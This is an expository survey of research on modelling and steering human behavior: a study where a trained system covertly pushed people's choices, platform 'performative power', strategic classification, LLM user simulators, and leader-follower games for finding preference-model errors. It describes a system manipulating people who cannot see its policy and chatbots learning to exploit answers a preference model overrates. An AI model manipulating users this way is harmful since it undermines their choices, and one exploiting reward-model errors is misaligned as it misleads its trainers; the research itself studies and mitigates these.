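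The same method can be used for a goal that people do not share. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Human Decision-Making* (2020), Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan trained neural networks to imitate people in simple tasks, then trained a second system to influence those networks and tested it on real people.

In one task, people repeatedly chose between two options, and the system decided when each option would give a reward. The system had to make rewards available equally often for both options, but it got people to choose its target option about 70 percent of the time. It did this largely by placing the other option's rewards in rounds when the person was unlikely to choose it, so those rewards went unnoticed. In another task, people had to press a key for one symbol and hold back for another. The system increased mistakes by almost 25 percent by arranging the order of the symbols.

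The third task was an investment game in which people sent money to the system, the money grew, and the system decided how much to return. One version of the system learned to maximize its own earnings, and another learned to equalize the two sides' earnings. Both succeeded, so the same model of human responses could be used to exploit people or to treat them fairly.

This is the clearest case in which a leader benefited from predictable human behavior. But commitment works because followers observe it, and here people did not know how the system chose. In the first task, a person who knew the policy would have had good reason to switch at unexpected moments. The system's advantage came from people not knowing its policy, as the leader's did when Pita and colleagues planned for students who had not seen where the guards stood.

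#### How far a platform can move its users

Companies that run online platforms can influence people without modeling each of them. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) define this ability in *Performative Power*. For each policy that a platform could adopt, one compares every user's behavior under that policy with the user's current behavior and averages the differences. The platform's performative power is the largest such average:

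performative power = max over policies f of the average distance between (behavior now) and (behavior under f).

Performative power differs from the value of commitment, which is what the leader gains by committing. A platform might be able to change what people do without profiting from it. The paper connects the two by proving that a firm with little performative power can do little better than optimize for people's present behavior, while a firm with a lot of performative power may profit by steering them.

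Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured this power for online search in *An Engine Not a Camera*. Volunteers installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results, as if the search company had changed its ranking. The researchers estimated from tens of thousands of clicks that moving the top result down one place reduced its clicks by roughly 40 percent.

This estimate is more reliable than one based on a response model because it compares people's actual behavior under randomly assigned rankings. The comparison also shows that past clicks are poor evidence of what people want, because many of them reflect the ranking, just as ranger records partly reflect where rangers went.

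Search users resemble followers in that they respond to a policy the company sets, but they have little reason to work against it and cannot see the alternatives. The random changes were too irregular for anyone to learn. If a company consistently put worse results first, its power might shrink as users came to trust the top result less.

### Applicants who know the rule

Banks, schools and websites often publish the rules they use to judge people, or let people work them out. Strategic classification is the study of how people then change their applications to pass. The usual model assumes best response, meaning that applicants change an application only if acceptance is worth the change, and then only enough to pass.

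Suppose a bank lends to anyone with a credit score of at least 620, a loan is worth 30 to each applicant, and raising a score costs 1 per point. If applicants best respond, everyone between 590 and 619 should move to exactly 620, leaving a gap below the cutoff and a cluster at it. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) prove in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* that best response always produces such breaks if it changes anyone's behavior.

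Real data often don't show scores clustering just above a cutoff. In 2003, many American lenders used a cutoff of 620 for their best loans, but the distribution of credit scores was smooth. Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a clean test, because lenders consider more than one score. Yelp's restaurant ratings show no significant jump at the points where the site rounds up to the next half star. Scores on New York's high school exit exams did cluster just above the passing mark, but only while teachers could adjust their own students' marks.

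The assumption also affects which rule looks best. Suppose only applicants who start at 620 or above will repay. A bank that expects best response can raise the cutoff to 650 and predict that it will approve exactly the applicants who will repay. Those who start below 620 would have to spend more than the loan is worth to reach 650, while everyone else can still afford to reach it.

Someone who starts at 625 has to spend 25 to get a loan worth 30. If that person doesn't bother, the bank loses a good customer. The plan depends on people acting on small advantages, and Yang and colleagues found that people in security games often fail to do so. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that, within a broad class of response models, assuming best response leads to the rule that imposes the highest costs on qualified applicants.

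A bank that regularly refits its rule to new applications may also fail to reach a stable rule, one that is optimal for the applications it produces. Stable rules exist when all applicants best respond, but they disappear if any fraction of randomly chosen applicants ignore the bank's rule.

Jagadeesan and colleagues propose a noisy response model, in which each applicant best responds to a slightly wrong version of the rule. With this noise, the predicted distribution becomes smooth, stable rules can still exist when some applicants do not respond, and the best cutoff is lower. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of research on predictions that change what they predict, also presents this model as a remedy for the problems of best response. Noisy response plays much the same role as quantal response in security games, although the errors come from misreading the rule rather than from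 choosing carelessly.

#### What people did

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) ran a large field experiment in Kenya, reported in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, in which they paid people according to rules that scored how they used their phones. They also measured how hard it was for people to change different habits, and designed rules that relied less on habits that were easy to change. These did better than rules from standard machine learning, even when people could see exactly how the rules worked.

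Knowing the rule did not always lead people to respond to it well. According to Jagadeesan and colleagues, people in the experiment sometimes put effort into changing their behavior in the wrong direction. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) report user studies in which people misjudged how much each part of a rule counted. They also show theoretically that such errors can leave the firm either better or worse off than if everyone were rational, so designing a rule for best responses is not necessarily the cautious choice.

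Strategic classification is the setting in this section closest to a security game. In both, a leader commits to a rule that followers can observe before they act, and the leader's interests partly conflict with theirs. But a classification rule is usually not random, so an applicant who understands it knows the outcome in advance. The leader also faces many applicants who each matter little, whereas in a security game one unexpected attack can be a disaster.

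### Language models that play the user

Companies want to train chatbots on conversations with users, and a language model can cheaply simulate thousands of these conversations. The simplest method is to instruct a model to act as a user. Several recent studies have measured how much these simulated users differ from real ones.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that AI agents doing customer service tasks succeeded 63.6 percent of the time with real people and up to 77.8 percent with simulated customers. The simulated customers were wordy and polite, gave all the relevant information at once, and put up with the agents' errors. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared 24 simulators with real users in coding and writing, and found that the simulators missed some common behaviors and produced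 others that real users did not show.

A simulator can also do one task well and another badly. *AutoSim* (2026) tested a language model that simulated a person searching for information. Its relevance judgments produced much the same ranking of search systems as expert judgments did. But its messages averaged 37.5 words, compared with 12.8 for real users, and its queries hardly ever retrieved the same passages as real users' queries.

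These studies compare simulated and real behavior, but they don't show what happens after a chatbot is trained with a simulator. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of one small chatbot with different simulated users and kept everything else the same. One simulated user was a language model instructed to play a user. Another was the same model after further training on messages that people had written to chatbots.

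Other language models scored each practice conversation. Then 283 people worked on a piece of writing with two chatbots side by side, choosing the better response at each step for at least five steps. The table shows the automated scores, out of 100, and how often people preferred each trained chatbot to the original.

| Chatbot | Score with role-playing user | Score with user trained on human messages | Preferred by people over the original |
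|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Practiced with role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Practiced with user trained on human messages | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

Training with the role-playing user simulator raised the chatbot's score by 20 points in conversations with that simulator, but people saw no significant difference from the original chatbot. The two trained chatbots looked equally good in tests with the role-playing simulator. In tests with the other simulator, their scores were almost 10 points apart, and people chose the higher-scoring one 57.3 percent of the time in a direct comparison.

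Even the better simulator overstated some gains. It rated the chatbot from the role-playing condition 12 points higher than the original, but people did not notice an improvement. The scoring models could be responsible, since the chatbots were trained to score well on the same models, or the chatbot may have improved at something other than the writing tasks that people tried.

More realistic instructions, such as telling the simulated user to be impatient, helped somewhat on an automated benchmark. Using a larger model to role-play the user produced no significant gain. A larger model did help if it had been trained on human messages, presumably because it learned to imitate them more closely. As with SUQR and quantal response, choosing the right form of model mattered more than making the model more powerful.

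Suh and colleagues point out that a simulator also has to stay realistic as the chatbot changes. The human messages in their training data were replies to older chatbots from 2023 and 2024. A new chatbot can lead the conversation into situations where the simulator has few human replies to learn from, and further training may push the chatbot toward those situations.

Like a security game, the experiment optimizes a policy against a model of how people respond, and it shows the gap between predicted and realized value unusually clearly. It does not involve strategic commitment, because users do not study the chatbot's policy before they write. The gap arose even though the participants were not trying to exploit the chatbot.

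### Searching for errors in preference models

Many developers train chatbots with a preference model that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. The chatbot learns to write answers that the model rates highly, including some it overrates. Similarly, an optimizer removes guards from gates where its response model wrongly predicts no attack.

*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) turns this kind of training into a game between two language models. The leader writes an answer, and the follower then tries to write another that the preference model will rate higher, so the leader learns to write answers that are hard to improve on.

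The follower sees the leader's actual answer before responding, not just the probability of each answer, so randomizing gains the leader nothing, unlike in a security game. Suppose two-thirds of people prefer answer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. If the leader picks one of the three at random, a follower who knows only the probabilities wins half of the comparisons on average, but a follower who sees the leader's answer can always choose the one that two-thirds of people prefer to it.

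Formenti, Agrawal and Garg use a similar game in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (October 2026) to find a preference model's errors. The follower tries to write an answer that makes five preference models disagree about which of the two answers is better, and the leader tries to write answers that prevent this. Human judgments aren't available during training, so the researchers treat disagreement as a sign that the models may be wrong.

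Disagreement among the five models is a useful but imperfect sign that their average prediction is wrong. On new comparisons, the average prediction was correct 92 percent of the time in the tenth of cases where the models disagreed least, and 59 percent of the time in the tenth where they disagreed most.

Formenti and colleagues then set a threshold that 10 percent of the untrained language models' comparisons exceeded. After training, about a third exceeded it. Comparisons above the threshold that were wrongly judged rose from 4.4 to 9.6 percent of the total.

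That doubling matters less if human labels are scarce. The figures imply that about 44 percent of the untrained models' flagged comparisons were errors, compared with 30 percent of the trained models'. A developer could generate more comparisons with the untrained models, keep the tenth with the most disagreement, and find more errors per label. The error rate across all comparisons was also higher for the untrained models, at 34 percent compared with 19 percent.

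This game has an explicit leader and follower with opposed payoffs, but it involves no people. A language model supplied the "correct" preferences, so the errors are departures from that model's judgment and may not be departures from human judgment. Formenti and colleagues have not yet retrained the preference models on the errors they found, so it is unknown whether doing so would make the models harder to exploit.
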